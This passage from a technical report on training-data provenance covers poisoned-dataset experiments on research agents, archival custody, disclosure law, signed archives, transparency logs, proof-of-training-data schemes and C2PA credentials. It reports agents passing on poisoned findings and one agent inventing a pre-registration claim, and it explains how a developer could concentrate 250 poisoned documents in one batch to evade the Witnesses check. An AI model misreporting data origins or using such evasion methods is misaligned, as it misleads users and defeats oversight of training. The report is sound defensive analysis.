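| It flagged the data as faulty or manipulated | 6.0% |

In 23 of the 27 runs in the last row, the agent blamed an honest mistake, so an agent recognised deliberate tampering in only four of the 450 runs. Codex was the most resistant, reporting poisoned findings without a caveat in 31.3% of its runs, compared with 55.3% for Claude Code and 62.0% for Gemini CLI. The false data worked about equally well in either direction. Prompts that asked for a critical analysis reduced the damage, partly because the agents downloaded the poisoned data less often, but did not reliably improve detection. One agent claimed that a poisoned dataset came from a pre-registered study, although there was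 no such claim in the README.

In a second set of 450 runs, Gyevnár and colleagues tested two defences. When they told the agent to behave like a rigorous, sceptical scientist, 16.7% of runs still produced poisoned findings with no caveat. Adding an audit of the data's provenance reduced this to zero. In the audit, the agent looked for papers that cited the dataset, checked its popularity, searched for statistical oddities, compared it with related datasets and considered whether someone might have manipulated it. The agent still used the poisoned data in 40% of these runs, but always noticed a problem or added a caveat. Zero failures in 150 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

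A forger who knew about the audit could probably avoid detection more often. Disagreement with related datasets and statistical oddities, such as impossible values, were the best predictors of whether an agent rated the data as high-risk, and a careful forger can avoid impossible values. Popularity is easy to fake because every platform in the study except GitHub counts the owner's own downloads.

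The study also provides little direct evidence about pretraining, because its agents fetched tables of numbers while they worked and nobody trained a model on the data. Checks for impossible values would rarely help with a billion pages of prose. But comparing data with related sources would also apply to purchased text, and the results are a reason not to accept a seller's description of its files as evidence of what they contain.

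### What an archive asks for, and what a buyer could

When an archive acquires records, the previous owner signs a deed of gift or transfer that identifies the material, states that the owner has the right to hand it over and sets any limits on its use. When the material arrives, staff make an accession record of its date of arrival, source, quantity and condition. The international standard for archival description, ISAD(G), has separate fields for the history of earlier holders and the immediate source of acquisition, so naming only the last seller isn't enough to complete the first. Archivists also try to inspect a collection before accepting it, preferably where its creator kept it.

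A developer could write most of this into a purchase contract. The accession record is the one item the developer has to produce itself, by hashing the files on arrival and noting who received them, from whom and under which contract.

| What to require | What it would show | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|
| A signed deed that lists every file with its hash | Exactly which files the broker sold and vouched for | That nobody altered them earlier |
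| Names of all earlier holders, with dates | Whom to ask about each stage | That the list is complete |
| The original captures or publishers' exports, with addresses and dates | How far the delivered text differs from what the broker first received | That the broker received the publisher's real text |
| A log of filtering, merging and rewriting, with the code | How the broker says it made the files, in a form the buyer can rerun | Why the originals say what they say |
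| Copies of the licences from the rights holders | The basis on which the broker claims it may sell | That the signatories owned the rights |
| A warranty of origin, with compensation if it is false | Who pays for a mistake | Anything about the text |
| The right to inspect systems and contact sources | Whether the broker's account survives an outside check | That the parts nobody checked are sound |
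| Notice of later corrections, withdrawals and incidents | Which records to remove from the next version | That the broker will find every problem |
| Permission to name the supplier publicly | Where outsiders can look for errors | That anyone will look |

Original files and the names of earlier holders are more useful than a warranty because the developer can test them. Relying on a warranty takes the least work, and the warranty gives an honest broker a reason to be careful. But a broker can sign one in good faith and still be wrong about what happened two sales earlier, and any compensation is limited to what the broker can pay.

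Contacting a random sample of the named sources can be an efficient way to detect false attributions. Suppose that 20 of the 400 newspaper archives in the bundle did not come from the papers named as their sources. A developer who asked 60 of the papers at random whether they had supplied the articles would have about a 96% chance of asking about at least one of the 20. If only one archive were falsely attributed, the chance would fall to 15%, and the developer would have to ask nearly all the papers to be reasonably sure of finding it. Even if a paper confirmed that it sold its archive, the broker might have altered the archive before delivering it. To check for changes, the developer would need hashes or sample articles from the paper.

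A broker may refuse to identify its sources for fear that the developer will buy from them directly. The broker and the developer could then appoint an auditor who sees the names, contacts the sources and reports only the result. The developer has to trust the auditor, but the auditor has less reason than the broker to overlook a problem.

### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

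The Commission's template requires less detail about purchased data than about scraped data. Most providers have to list the top 10% of domains their crawlers scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. For data licensed from rights holders, a provider only has to state that it has such licences and what types of content they cover, such as text or images. For private datasets from other suppliers, including brokers, the provider has to name those already publicly known and can describe the rest in general terms. A newspaper could therefore be named if the provider scraped its site, but not if the provider bought the same articles in a bundle.

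California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data that includes the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when the data was collected, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it. Because the summary only has to be high-level, a developer could give an answer such as "licensed news content", even though asking for sources or owners sounds stricter than the EU's template.

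Neither law requires hashes, a list of earlier holders or an account of how the developer checked a supplier's claims, so a developer could comply with both and know almost nothing about the custody of the data it bought.

Developers' own documents have been no more specific. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, mentions information obtained through partnerships with third parties. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, lists non-public data from third parties, and Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from the same month, lists data under commercial licences. None of the three names a supplier or gives the share of training data that was bought. Suppliers disclose more. News Corp names OpenAI and Meta as licensees in its court filing, though it doesn't identify the models that trained on its articles.

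## Signatures, public logs and proofs of what a model was trained on

Outsiders have to trust a developer's summary of its training data, and buyers have to trust a broker's description of its files. Cryptographic methods can check some of these claims. Different methods apply at different stages between the web server and the training run, and all of them still require trusting someone.

| Method | What it proves, and to whom | Who has to be honest | Main cost |
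|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web archive | To anyone: a certain organisation packaged these captures at about this time | The organisation that made the captures | Looking after keys |
| Proof of a TLS session | To whoever joined the connection: this server sent these bytes | For everyone else, the party that joined | Seconds, and sometimes tens of megabytes, per page |
| Transparency log | To all its users: they see the same list of releases | Enough of the log's independent witnesses | Running the log for years |
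| Signed step record | To later holders: the signer states that these inputs produced these outputs | The signer, and the makers of the software it used | Hashing and signing at every step |
| Proof of training data | To outsiders: the declared data produced this model | In the most practical scheme so far, nobody, provided the developer can't crack a program on its own computers | Extra time and memory in training |

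### Signed captures

The capture of the Saturn article has no signature. Archives can sign their captures using WACZ, a format that packs WARC files, an index and a manifest of hashes into one ZIP file. *WACZ Signing and Verification* (Kreymer, Cushman and Summers) explains how to sign the manifest's hash, so that one signature covers the whole package.

In the basic form, the package includes a signature and a public key but nothing to show who owns the key. In the fuller form, the signer uses the private key for a domain's TLS certificate, where the domain might belong to a university library. A timestamp server then signs the signature together with the time, and the verifier checks that this time is within ten minutes of the package's stated creation time. A developer who later obtains the package can confirm that whoever held the library's key signed exactly these files at about that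 time.

Signing takes little computing, and the Harvard Library Innovation Lab has published a small software library for it. But signing still requires trust in whoever made the capture, as Kreymer and colleagues acknowledge. A dishonest institution could write a page, store it as a capture of Wikipedia and sign the package. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives*, which describes captures meant as legal evidence, therefore overstates the protection in calling it an "unbreakable digital chain of custody".

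### Proving what a server sent

The library could get away with this because an ordinary HTTPS connection leaves no evidence that a third party can check. When a crawler connects to Wikipedia, the server proves its identity by signing part of the opening exchange. The two sides then agree on secret keys, which the server uses to encrypt the page and to compute an authentication code for each piece of it. The crawler can trust these codes because only it and the server have the keys, but it can't use them to prove to anyone else where the page came from, since it could have computed equally valid codes for a page it had invented.

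Publishers could solve this by signing their pages, but they would have to change their servers or attach content credentials under the C2PA standard. TLSNotary, an open-source project, works with unmodified servers. In its stronger mode, the crawler and a second party, the verifier, carry out the opening exchange of the connection together. They use multi-party computation, which lets two computers calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. Neither holds the complete keys, so the crawler can't compute valid codes for invented text. From the server's side, the connection looks like an ordinary visit from the crawler.

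TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster alternative, in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between crawler and server and keeps a copy. The crawler then proves that the page it shows matches the recorded traffic, using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the statement is true. This mode assumes that no attacker controls the network between the verifier and the server. The server sees the verifier's IP address and may block it if it belongs to a data centre.

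TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives average times for a tiny page of 2 KB:

| Connection | Multi-party mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

In multi-party mode, the crawler has to upload about 30 MB before the connection begins. Doing this for each of the 2.2 billion pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 release would mean uploading 66 petabytes, more than 150 times the size of the pages. Longer pages require larger uploads. The formula in TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an estimate of about 60 MB for the Saturn article, which is 635 KB uncompressed.

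Much of this effort goes into hiding private data, such as a bank balance, from the verifier, which is unnecessary for a public page. TLSNotary (2026) has a shortcut for responses that the crawler reveals in full, which keeps the response-side overhead from growing with the page's length. For public data, the project's FAQ recommends a method with even less overhead, which is to place the third party in the middle of the connection and let it read the page. The third party then does much the same job as a second crawler that signs its own captures.

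A developer who downloads a crawl a year later can't act as the verifier, because the verifier has to take part during the crawl. Someone else, whom TLSNotary calls a notary, has to do that and sign the result. A notary who colludes with the crawler can vouch for a session that never happened. Even without collusion, a proof doesn't show that the server sent other visitors the same page. The TLSNotary software is also immature. It supports only TLS 1.2, an older version that most servers still accept, and PSE, the research group behind it, scheduled the first production-grade release for the second half of 2026.

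### One hash for a whole release

Once a crawl or corpus is complete, its maintainer can commit to every record in it by publishing a single hash. The usual method is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

Suppose a release has four records. Real hashes are far too long to work with by hand, so let the records' hashes be 17, 42, 58 and 93. We combine two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits.

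| Combine | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1 and 2 | 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345 | 45 |
| Records 3 and 4 | 3 × 58 + 7 × 93 = 825 | 25 |
| The two results | 3 × 45 + 7 × 25 = 310 | 10 (the root) |

If someone edits record 3 and its hash becomes 61, the second result changes to 34 and the root to 73. Anyone who kept the original root of 10 can tell that the release has changed. A forger would quickly find a different record that still gave 10 with two-digit hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

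A user who has only record 3 can check it against the root without seeing the other records. The maintainer supplies two numbers, 93 (the hash of record 4) and 45 (the result for records 1 and 2). The user hashes record 3 to get 58, combines 58 with 93 to get 25, then combines 45 with 25 to get 10 and compares that with the root. For a release of 2.2 billion pages, this proof needs at most 32 hashes, or about one kilobyte, while a manifest of every page's hash would take 70 gigabytes.

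Users can also check that old records stay the same as the tree grows. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the example of a tree that grows from four records to seven. The new root combines the old root with one hash that covers the three new records. If the old root is 10 and that hash is 66, the new root is 92, the last two digits of 3 × 10 + 7 × 66 = 492. A user who kept the old root can repeat this calculation to confirm that the first four records have not changed. Other cases need a few more hashes, but at most about one per level of the tree.

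### Catching a maintainer who shows two versions

A root protects users only if they all have the same one. Suppose a maintainer gives most users the genuine release, with root 10, and gives one AI laboratory an altered version under the same name, with root 73. The laboratory's files match the root it received, so its checks pass.

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but can't silently change. Browser makers rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued TLS certificates, and Laurie and colleagues note that the design would work for any kind of data. For datasets, the maintainer would log the name and root hash of each release, and users would refuse any release whose root hash was missing. If a dishonest maintainer sent a laboratory an altered version without logging its root hash, the laboratory's software would reject it. Logging both the original and altered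 versions would leave two root hashes for one release, which anyone who checked the log could see.

The log's operator could help the maintainer deceive the laboratory by showing it a false copy of the whole log. Laurie and colleagues admit this weakness and tell users to treat the log as a trusted third party. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, describes a remedy in which independent computers, called witnesses, sign the log's current root. A witness signs a new root only after checking that the log still contains everything in the last version it signed.

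Users can then require signatures from, say, 10 of 15 witnesses. Two contradictory versions of the log would need 20 signatures in total, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. According to the article, custodians around the world already hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices. But a single team, TrustFabric, operates the network and backs it with its reputation, so the devices are less independent than 15 separately run witnesses would be.

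Witnesses don't examine what the log entries contain. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* treats that as a separate check and warns that people often forget it. A log could therefore work correctly while recording a poisoned corpus, which all users would then receive.

A log entry also doesn't preserve the data. If the owners of *fineweb-2* had logged a root for each version, the roots would have survived the merging of the dataset's history, but nobody could have rebuilt the old files from them. Logs themselves are hard to keep. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, Valsorda (2026) announced the end of a certificate log, offered its contents as a file-sharing download and asked for suggestions about where to store larger logs long term.

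### Signed records of each processing step

Crawled text goes through extraction, filtering and deduplication between the crawl's release and a training run. Source code also passes through many tools before it reaches users, and software developers have built ways to sign each step.

With in-toto, whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the required steps and whose key may sign each one. A verifier then checks, for example, that the files leaving the extractor are the same files that entered the filter. If an intruder edits the extracted text in storage, the hashes won't match. But if the intruder takes over the filtering program, its signed record will contain the correct hashes of the altered output, and the check will pass.

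SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard such records are to forge. Its lowest build level requires only that a record exist. The next requires a hosted build service to sign the record. The third also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the code it runs, so a user of the service can't forge a record. The verifier then has to trust the service instead of an individual engineer.

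The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a method for signing finished models. It hashes all of a model's files and signs the list of hashes, so a user can tell who published the model and whether anyone has altered it since. The signature doesn't show what data went into the model. A corpus maker could sign a dataset the same way, producing a signed hash manifest.

Some of these tools can also carry descriptions of datasets. SPDX, a standard format for listing the contents of software, gained fields for datasets in 2024, including fields for how the makers collected and prepared the data. An in-toto record can include an SPDX document, and signing the record ties the description to particular files and to a person or organisation who can answer for it. The signature doesn't show that the description is true.

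Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA can't represent the lineage of AI systems, because a model has many sources in many organisations and training doesn't give the same result twice. This seems too pessimistic about corpora, since an in-toto record can list any number of inputs and a verifier can usually rerun an extractor or filter and get the same output. The objection is stronger for training and for text that a language model has rewritten.

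Signed records also depend on the security of the software that makes them. Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised component to get into the publishing system of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to language models, and released a version with a backdoor. If that system had signed its releases automatically, the malicious version would presumably have had a valid signature. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects relies on 11,508 other packages, and a flaw in any of them could give an attacker similar access.

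### Proving what data a model saw

Many developers already log their training runs. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) presents a tool that records a run's inputs, settings and outputs in a standard format. Such a log helps the developer reconstruct its own work, but an outsider cannot tell whether the developer left something out.

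Proof-of-training-data schemes are meant to close this gap. An auditor could repeat the whole training run, but that would take about as much computation as the original. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reviews several less demanding approaches. Zero-knowledge proofs can verify every calculation without revealing the data, but one leading system needs up to a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters. Another approach is to save copies of the model during training and repeat randomly chosen stretches, which takes substantial resources from both the developer and the auditor.

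Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published a faster, statistical method in 2023. A model fits text better just after training on it, so saved copies of the model show whether it trained on the declared data in the declared order. The method is weak against added data, because a model that also trained on a few secret documents still shows the expected pattern for the declared data.

Liu and Sharma's own system, Witnesses, is meant to catch additions as well as omissions and substitutions. It runs alongside training and keeps a record of every update, the step in which a model adjusts its parameters after reading a batch of text:

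1. Before the update, the system records a hash of the batch, along with short fingerprints of the model's parameters and of the optimizer's state (figures that the training algorithm carries over from one update to the next).
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new parameters and the new state.
3. It then draws a random number based on the record so far, which decides whether to check this update. The developer can't predict the result.
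4. If the draw selects the update, the system repeats the calculation with the declared batch and compares the outcome.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the one before, and never uses that signing key again.

A verifier later receives the chain of records and the finished model and checks that they are consistent. Each record's starting parameters must match the previous record's final parameters, so an extra update between two records would break the chain. Training rarely gives identical results on another machine, but repeating an update immediately on the same machine avoids this problem.

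In tests that checked 1% of updates, Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of secret additions, omissions and substitutions in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Detection is this likely because a developer has to escape every check. If a check always exposes an altered update, the chance of catching a developer who alters *k* updates is 1 − 0.99^*k*.

| Altered updates | Chance of detection |
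|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 250 | 92% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

The chance of detection depends on the number of altered updates, and Liu and Sharma spread their alterations evenly through training, which makes them easier to catch. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used came to about 420,000 tokens. Large models often process millions of tokens in one update, so a developer could put all 250 documents into a single batch and have a 99% chance of escaping detection. It is unclear whether poison delivered all at once would leave a lasting backdoor, since Souly and colleagues scattered theirs at random. Checking more updates would make detection more likely but would slow training further.

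The calculation also assumes that a check detects every alteration. Secret text normally changes the optimizer's state, which the check compares in full. But the mathematical guarantee is much weaker against someone who changes only the parameters, in a way designed to preserve the fingerprint. Liu and Sharma tried such an attack on a model with 100 million parameters, and the fingerprint still revealed every change that meaningfully affected the model's output.

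The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2.02 billion parameters trained on two processors. The smallest model tested had 100 million parameters. Today's leading models are far larger and train on thousands of processors, so the system's effect on their training time and memory use is unknown.

The verifier has to trust a program that runs on the developer's own computers and holds secret keys. Its makers scrambled the code so that the developer can't extract the keys or change how the program works. As a test, they told an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a certificate using the software, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They haven't commissioned a professional security audit, and scrambled code has a poor record. Cryptographers broke a pioneering 2002 design for hiding keys this way within two years. The program could instead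 prove its own steps cryptographically, which would remove the need to trust the scrambling but make the system slower.

Witnesses protects outsiders from a dishonest developer. An honest developer who unknowingly trains on a poisoned corpus still gets a valid certificate, because the poison was part of the declared data. If someone later discovers the poison, the developer could use the records, which include hashes of every short run of tokens in each batch, to find the first update that used a known bad page, unless a language model had reworded the page.

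### How signatures age

A developer may need to verify a capture decades after someone signed it, but the TLS certificate used to verify the signature is valid for at most 200 days if it was issued since March 2026. A signed WACZ package therefore needs a timestamp to show that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. The timestamp server's certificate will expire too, so an archive has to get a new timestamp over the old one before that happens, and keep doing so for as long as it holds the package.

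The weakening of signature algorithms over time is a more serious problem. Most signatures in use today rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Anyone with one could work out the secret key from the public key, then sign forged captures with any date. Genuine old signatures would then prove nothing unless other evidence showed that they existed before forgery became possible.

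Official advice on replacing these algorithms became more urgent in late 2026. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, set out which signature standards are vulnerable and which should replace them. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. The NSA's programme has a deadline on 1 January, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Britain's NCSC also advised urgent action, and *Governments, Tech Giants Urge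 Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports similar calls from Australia and eight large technology companies.

The agencies haven't published the discoveries, and experts disagree about what they affect. According to *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026), Filippo Valsorda, whose log closed in January, inferred from the NSA's list of algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already required larger keys. This matters for web archives because WACZ packages use elliptic-curve signatures, as do many transparency logs and their witnesses.

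Anthropic found a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that using the attack against ML-DSA itself would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The group still recommends moving to post-quantum methods, at the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another.

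WACZ is poorly suited to that last recommendation because its specification requires an elliptic-curve key, allows only one signature per package and forbids extra fields. An archive therefore can't add a post-quantum signature alongside the old one. But it can hash the whole signed package and have the hash signed or logged separately. If it does this before anyone breaks the old algorithm, the separate signature or log entry will show that the package already existed by then.

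A Merkle tree makes ML-DSA signatures practical for a large collection, because only the root has to be signed. A signature at the highest security level takes up 4,627 bytes, so signing each of the 2.2 billion pages in the November crawl separately would produce about 10 terabytes of signatures. Some log witnesses have already started to switch to ML-DSA. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists witnesses with an ML-DSA key as well as the older kind.

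### TrustChain and ARCHANGEL

Archivists worried about expiring signatures well before these announcements. Vladimir Bralić, Hrvoje Stančić and colleagues developed TrustChain in connection with InterPARES Trust. It is designed to avoid repeated timestamping. When an archive receives a signed record, several institutions check the signature while its certificate is still valid. If enough of them agree, they enter the record's hash and the result in a shared blockchain, a list in which each block includes the hash of the previous one. Later readers rely on that entry instead of the expired certificate. They have to trust that most of the institutions checked honestly, and the blockchain's hashes and signatures will eventually need replacing.

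ARCHANGEL, a project of the University of Surrey, the UK National Archives and the Open Data Institute, also used a blockchain that several archives maintained together. The national archives of the UK, Estonia and Norway took part in a trial. Archives have to convert old videos to new formats, and each conversion changes an ordinary hash even though the picture looks the same. The project therefore trained a neural network to compute a hash from the video's picture and sound. This hash stays nearly the same after a conversion but changes if someone tampers with the content.

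Web text has a similar problem, because each extractor produces a file with a different hash from the same page. A tolerant hash would be riskier for text, however, because it would have to ignore a missing menu or a changed line break but detect the deletion of the word "not" from a sentence about a medicine.

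## Content credentials attached by publishers

A publisher can sign a page before any crawler fetches it, so that nobody has to trust later holders about where it came from. The main format is the content credential, a signed statement that is attached to a piece of content and records its origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, writes the standard. Some cameras, photo editors and image generators already attach credentials, but the standard's rules for web pages are new.

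### What a credential contains

Take the earlier example of a regional newspaper that prints the wrong dose of a medicine, and suppose that its publishing software attaches a credential to the article. C2PA (2026) sets out the procedure in version 2.3 of its specification:

1. The software gathers assertions, which are statements about the article, such as which program the writer used and what an editor changed.
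2. It hashes the article and adds the hash as another assertion. C2PA calls this a hard binding, because changing any hashed byte breaks it.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, the technical name for a credential.
4. It can also get a timestamp from an outside server, as the signer of a WACZ package does.

Every manifest must begin with an action that created or opened the file, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*. If an editor changes the article in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest and keeps the old one.

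To check the credential, a program recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and checks whether the authority that issued the signer's certificate is on C2PA's trust list. The authorities on this list issue certificates to hardware and software, so a valid signature may identify a camera model or a publishing program instead of the newspaper. The newspaper can name itself in a separate identity assertion, but C2PA no longer defines how to express identity there, and the assertion is only as secure as the identity scheme its creator chose. A developer who wants proof that a particular newspaper signed would probably have to keep its own list of newspapers' certificates.

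The standard also allows soft bindings, which software can use to search a repository for a credential that has been separated from its content. A soft binding is either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, a value computed from the content that also matches near-identical copies. A match shows that two texts are closely related, but they could still differ in a detail such as a dose.

C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can cryptographically verify as untampered, which is narrower than the archivists' definition. Under its guiding principles, the specification's writers should not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". The newspaper's article can therefore give the wrong dose even if its credential is valid.

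### Plain text and web pages

Version 2.3, from January 2026, has an appendix for plain text but none for web pages. Version 2.4 followed in April. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists the three methods it defines:

| Method | Where the credential goes | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | At the end of the text | Plain text and copied passages |
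| Marked block | In a comment or at the top of the file | Program code, Markdown, XML |
| HTML element | In the page's head, as the credential itself or a link to it | Web pages |

According to the documentation of *c2pa-html 0.2.0*, an independent implementation, the standard's preferred method is for a web page to link to its credential, and the hash then covers the whole page, including the link. If the page contains the credential itself, the hash covers everything except that element. Both hashes apply to the exact bytes, so the binding breaks if a delivery network removes spare spaces or an anti-spam service alters e-mail addresses, as one did in the study by Aturban and colleagues. The newspaper therefore has to sign the page after the last program has finished changing it.

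Readers' comments are awkward for the same reason. If the newspaper builds them into its pages, it has to sign a page again whenever someone comments on it, and its signature then covers the commenter's words as well as its own.

The method for plain text uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally set the form of the character before them. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can write any file as a string of invisible characters that survives copying and pasting. But *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a paper for Unicode's technical committee, points out that this use violates Unicode's rules for the characters. It suggests that the EU's AI Act may have created the urgency behind the scheme, because Article 50 requires AI providers to mark machine-generated text in a machine-readable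 way. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) record a long discussion of fragility, security and conformance, after which the committee recommended a formal liaison with C2PA.

Dataset makers have their own reasons to dislike these strings. The documentation of *c2pa-warc 0.2.1* describes a sample manifest that is 3,576 bytes long. It would take up as much as 14 KB when written in variation selectors, several times the size of a 500-word article. A model trained on the result would process thousands of meaningless tokens. A pipeline that kept such strings would also keep anything else encoded the same way, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

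### Stating terms for AI training

A publisher can include its preferences about AI use of its content in the credential. The assertion that records these preferences used to be part of the C2PA standard. In March 2024, Rosenthol, of Adobe, explained on a mailing list that it had moved, technically unchanged, to a separate group that deals with identity, authorship and ownership.

The Creator Assertions Working Group's draft *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) covers four uses: mining a file for patterns, giving it to a trained model as input, training a generative model on it, and training other models, such as classifiers. For each use, the publisher can choose "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained". "Constrained" means that the developer should look for further terms or ask for them, and treat the use as not allowed if it finds none. The newspaper could therefore let a developer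 train a spam filter, but not a language model, on its article.

A robots.txt file applies only to crawlers that visit a site. A signed assertion can accompany each copy of a page, which would help a developer who gets a newspaper article from a broker without visiting the newspaper's site. This works only if every intermediary keeps the credential and the developer reads it, and the format does not stop a developer from ignoring it.

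### The newspaper's page in a crawl

Common Crawl's crawler stores a page's HTML, so whether the credential reaches the archive depends on where the newspaper put it.

| Stage | Credential inside the page | Link to a credential | Invisible characters in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARC file | Kept | Only the link kept, unless the crawler also fetches the credential | Kept |
| Text extraction | Normally discarded with the page's head | Link normally discarded | May survive |
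| Text cleaning | Already gone | Already gone | Lost if the pipeline strips invisible characters |
| Check against the finished text | Impossible, because the hash covers the HTML | Impossible, for the same reason | Fails if any of the hashed text has changed |

Someone with the WARC file can still check a credential embedded in the page, unless the page exceeded the 5 MiB limit and the crawler truncated it. The page's capture doesn't include credentials embedded in the newspaper's photographs, because it contains only the photographs' URLs.

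For dataset makers to check credentials routinely, crawlers would have to fetch linked credentials along with the pages. Storage would be manageable, because if each of the 2.2 billion pages in the November 2026 crawl had a credential as large as the sample, the credentials would total about 7.9 terabytes, or 2% of the crawl's uncompressed size. But each linked credential would need a separate request, which could nearly double the number of requests.

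The dataset maker would then have to run the check before extracting the text, and save the signer, the date and the result next to the page's address. A later user would have to trust the maker's record or go back to the WARC file and repeat the check and the extraction.

C2PA defines no method for signing WARC files. *c2pa-warc 0.2.1* proposes adding a manifest as the last record in the file. Common Crawl could sign its own files this way, but as with a signed WACZ package, the signature would come from the archive rather than the original publisher.

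### How often credentials survive and verify

There are few firm figures on how widely content credentials are adopted or how often they survive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip credentials, but gives no rates. C2PA acknowledges that the standard does not protect against someone removing a credential completely.

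Anyone could easily measure how often credentials appear on web pages by searching Common Crawl's stored HTML for the two elements that version 2.4 defines. If a random sample of 3,000 pages contained neither element, the share of pages in the crawl with either one would almost certainly be below 0.1%. Finding plain-text credentials would require a separate search for long runs of variation selectors.

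More is known about failures of verification. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues analysed the specification, the software that checks credentials and C2PA's product certification programme. They concluded that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

Adam Horshack showed how to make Nikon's Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image as if it were a photograph. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the image's signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

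The standard makes this possible by leaving the revocation check optional. C2PA made it optional to protect privacy, because the only method the standard permits involves asking a server about the certificate, which can reveal what someone is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that downloading a list of revoked certificates, which the standard forbids, would protect privacy much better.

They also found that someone can replace a credential's timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photograph's location out of the hash so that people can remove it later. The researchers changed the location in one of these photographs, and a certified checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. The HTML rules don't have this weakness, since they exclude only the credential itself from the hash. The problems with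 revocation and timestamps could affect any signed file, including a web page.

Credentials can also stop validating as they age. An image from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. According to the specification, a credential with a trusted timestamp should remain checkable indefinitely. Web archives can't rely on this, because corpora such as FineWeb include captures more than ten years old. It is safest to check a page's credential during the crawl, when the certificate is probably still valid.

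C2PA launched a certification programme in late 2025, which it says helps ensure that products handle credentials accurately. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme certifies products without any technical review. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard include some of their suggested changes, but they found that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. Their examples show that credentials can fail, but they didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. C2PA can fix most of these faults without changing the basic design.

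### For and against signing at the source

Supporters value credentials because the publisher, which knows where a text came from, states its origin, and later holders can't alter that statement unnoticed. In the earlier example of a newspaper archive that passes through an aggregator and a broker, the final buyer could verify each signed page without trusting either company or knowing who they are, as long as both companies pass on the original HTML instead of cleaned text.

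Credentials would also help with lapsed domains. A stranger who buys a hospital's old domain doesn't get the hospital's signing key. If the hospital had signed its pages for years, a developer could notice that the signatures stopped or that the signer changed. But hardly anyone would suspect an unsigned page while most pages are unsigned. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a credential as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". A developer who trained only on signed pages would have to exclude most of the web.

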